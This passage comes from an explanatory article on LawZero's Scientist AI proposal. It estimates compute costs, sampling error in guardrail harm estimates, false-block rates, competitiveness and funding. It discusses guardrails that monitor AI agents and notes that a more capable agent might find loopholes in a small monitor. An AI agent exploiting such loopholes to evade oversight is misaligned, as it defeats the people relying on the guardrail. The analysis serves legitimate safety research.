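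In the illustration, training from scratch takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning an existing 100-billion-parameter model on 100 billion contextualized tokens would take 6 × 10²², or 1% as many, and only those tokens would need relabelling. Training from scratch also gives up what other developers put into the existing model, including data that LawZero may not be able to get.

Bengio sees fine-tuning as workable and possibly good enough in practice, even without the guarantee. LawZero could measure whether deception declines as fine-tuning continues. If it does, that might persuade someone with more money to pay for a full training run from scratch.

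### How much work each record takes

The relabelling estimate assumed that the predictor takes no more computation to train than a language model. Bengio and colleagues argue that next-token predictions would be recoverable with the same architecture, data and computation. But a dataset can contain the same information in a form that is harder to learn from.

A language model learns from every token in a single pass, so a 1,000-token document gives it 1,000 training predictions. A predictor that returns one probability for each statement might get only 50 from the same document. To avoid wasting most of the text, the design would probably have to predict the words inside each communication act as well.

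The predictor also has to train on statements that nobody has observed. Suppose the Explainer proposes eight latent statements for a record. The network has to evaluate each statement and then the record itself, so it makes nine evaluations instead of one. If each takes as much compute as an ordinary pass over the record, doing this for the whole corpus would raise the training compute from 6 × 10²⁴ to 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Doing it for one record in ten would raise it by 80%. Storing the network's intermediate results for text the evaluations share would reduce both figures.

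Coherence checks add more computation. Testing whether a probability agrees with the average over a latent statement being true or false takes four evaluations of the network: one to estimate the probability directly, one to estimate the probability of the latent statement, and one for the prediction in each of the two cases.

Some of the training material isn't in a web crawl. The predictor has to learn what would happen if the system announced a given forecast, and Bengio and colleagues suggest building toy situations in which a forecast changes the outcome. Questions about harm also get a guaranteed share of training, even if they add little to the predictor's general ability.

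Bengio told Wiblin he didn't expect the cost to differ significantly from that of current models, because the network and the basic training method stay the same. That is a good reason to expect similar hardware and software, but the number of evaluations each record needs depends on a training algorithm that the 2026 paper leaves open.

### Averaging over possible explanations

A direct answer from the predictor takes one evaluation. A more careful answer averages over the possible truth values of latent statements. With eight statements, the system estimates the probability that the first is true, samples true or false with that probability, and repeats this for each of the others, taking the earlier choices into account. It then predicts the answer. Each sample takes nine evaluations, eight for the statements and one for the answer, so sixteen samples take 144.

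The average has a random error because another sixteen samples would come out differently. The usual measure of this is the standard error. For predictions between 0 and 1 it is at most

0.5 / √K

where K is the number of samples. The worst case is when half the samples give a prediction of 0 and half give 1.

| Method, with eight latent statements | Evaluations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 samples | 144 | up to 0.125 |
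| 100 samples | 900 | up to 0.05 |
| All 256 combinations of true and false | 511 | none |

The error is often much smaller. For example, the predictor gave a manufacturer a 0.05 probability of calling its compound toxic if the compound was toxic, and 0.01 if it wasn't. These probabilities are so close that 16 samples give a standard error of only about 0.005.

With eight fixed statements, evaluating every combination takes less computation than drawing 100 separate samples and eliminates sampling error. This becomes impractical as the number of statements grows. With 20 statements, there are more than a million combinations, while 16 samples take only 336 evaluations.

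Rare dangers are the hardest case for sampling. Suppose a proposed action causes harm only if a supplier has secretly changed a chemical, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. About 90% of the time, a set of 100 samples would miss the change entirely, and the system would report no risk. Estimating the risk to within about 10% would take around 100,000 samples, or 900,000 evaluations. But if the Explainer proposes the changed chemical and the system works out both cases and weights them by their probability, three evaluations are enough, so good proposals help a guardrail far more than extra samples do.

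The Explainer uses amortized inference, which does much of the search for relevant explanations in advance by training a network to suggest them. Without it, the system would have to search from scratch for every question. Suppose a fresh search takes 10,000 evaluations, the amortized method takes 144, and training the Explainer takes as much compute as a billion evaluations. After about 100,000 questions, the compute saved equals the compute used for training.

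The catch is that the Explainer may do badly on unfamiliar questions, and extra samples can't make up for something it never proposes.

Averaging over 16 samples takes more computation than a single evaluation, but the amount looks manageable for one question. If each of the nine statements has 20 tokens and the software reads the shared context only once, the 16 samples add 2,880 tokens. Current reasoning models can easily write a chain of thought that long before answering a difficult question. The samples can also run at the same time, whereas a chain of thought has to be written in order.

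A guardrail needs two estimates of harm for each action an agent proposes. With 16 samples per estimate, that is 288 evaluations per action, or 288,000 for a task with 1,000 actions. The system could use direct estimates first and average over samples only when an action looks doubtful. If 5% of actions did, the total would fall to 16,400. This reduction depends on direct estimates being good enough to spot the doubtful actions, and Bengio and colleagues warn that such estimates can be unreliable on unfamiliar questions.

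### Refusals and numbers

Withholding an answer when a prediction is uncertain takes little computation but can disrupt users' work. Suppose a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions. An agent that needs 100 such actions to finish a job would finish without interruption only 37% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require a guardrail that wrongly blocks only about one harmless action in a thousand.

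Developers can reduce false alarms by tolerating more risk, improving the predictor or using more computation on doubtful cases. People can also review the blocked actions, although this loses some of the speed that makes agents attractive. Bengio regards the risk threshold as a choice for society that depends on the kind of harm, but a company with impatient customers will feel pressure to set it high.

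Most users want a letter, a program or an explanation, which a predictor that returns probabilities doesn't provide directly. One could generate text by repeatedly asking the predictor which token comes next. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about 17 yes-or-no questions, each halving the list of candidates. A 500-token reply would then take about 8,500 evaluations, unless the network could produce all the token probabilities at once, as ordinary language models do.

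The more practical arrangement is to let an ordinary model write and have the predictor check its work. Wiblin estimated that this would roughly double the computing cost, because developers would need two models of similar ability, and Bengio agreed. He also said that a guardrail could use less computation because it specialises in predicting harm. But in the same interview, he criticised small monitors because a smarter agent might find a loophole in them. How much LawZero can shrink the guardrail therefore depends on how capable the agent is.

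### Whether the approach can compete

Bengio expects a Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model with the same data and computation. Its reasoning would consist of statements whose probabilities have to be consistent with each other, which should expose weak arguments. It would also try to learn causal mechanisms, which often stay the same when changes in the world alter the distribution of data. Learning them should help it cope better with new situations.

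Wiblin was sceptical because he thought companies would be investing more in the approach if it made models more capable. Bengio answered that companies didn't really understand it, because the mathematics wasn't public yet, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small improvements to current methods. The mathematics has been public since July 2026. Competition remains a plausible explanation, since a company that moved a fifth of its staff to an untested method could fall behind if the method failed. The lack of investment is only weak evidence either way, and the claim that the approach improves performance needs to be tested experimentally.

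A deeper objection is that a system which only studies existing records can't reliably learn what causes what, which is what it most needs to know. Two things can be correlated because one causes the other or because a third thing causes both, and without further assumptions, passive observation can't always distinguish these cases, however much data there is. An agent can change one of the two and see whether the other changes. On this view, LawZero is giving up the most efficient way to learn in exchange for safety.

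The objection is right about pure correlations, but the records contain more than correlations. Many describe experiments in which someone else made the change. Dates rule out some causal directions, and people often write down what caused what, though they are sometimes wrong. Bengio adds that the predictor could learn from the recorded actions of any agent and what followed them.

The predictor could also help choose new experiments. Suppose two theories are equally probable, and a test would come out positive with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The test would provide about 0.53 bits of information on average about which theory is right. A test with the same chance of a positive result under both theories would provide none. A scaffold could pick the most informative test that the guardrail rates as safe. The system could use the results only in later training or in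 the context of a query, so it would learn more slowly than one that updates itself after every action.

Practical skill is a related worry. Wiblin pointed out that a year or two earlier, very knowledgeable models had struggled to use a web page and needed a lot of extra training to become useful agents. The companies do much of that training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving results. LawZero rejects that method because of the goals it can create. Learning from recorded attempts may be a good substitute when the records cover the task well. It is likely to be worse when success depends on correcting mistakes that only this system makes, because nobody else's records will contain them.

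The competitive case looks strongest for a guardrail, which a company could add to its existing agents without changing how it trains them. The guardrail wouldn't need to write well or use a web browser, whereas a complete replacement for current agents would have to match them at everything customers pay for.

### LawZero's money and its first models

Before the 2026 paper came out, Bengio said LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for much more. In February 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the federal government had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that the lab was starting a fundraising campaign to grow to more than 200 staff.

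On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to it. Riehl (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero plans to expand its research team, open an office in Berlin and set up computing infrastructure in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

LawZero's funding could pay for a serious test. Suppose a processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs US$2 an hour. The illustrative run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations would then take about 4.2 million processor-hours, or around US$8 million. If every record took nine evaluations, the run would cost about US$75 million. LawZero could barely afford one run at that price, and not the many failures that usually come before a successful one. Bengio estimates that training a full-scale model from scratch would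 cost billions.

LawZero therefore plans to start with two small experiments. One would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary open models of the same size, trained on the same data. This is the cleaner test, because only the data format and training objective would differ. The other would fine-tune a larger existing model, preferably one that hasn't been through reinforcement learning.

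The fine-tuning experiment has already run into a measurement problem. LawZero wants to show that a model becomes more honest without losing ability. But Bengio said most of the open models LawZero had tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those tests. A drop in the score might then have nothing to do with the Scientist AI method. LawZero could separate the two effects by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the same text in its ordinary form, or by using new tests that no developer has seen.

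LawZero has not yet reported a trained predictor. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic book excerpt published that month.
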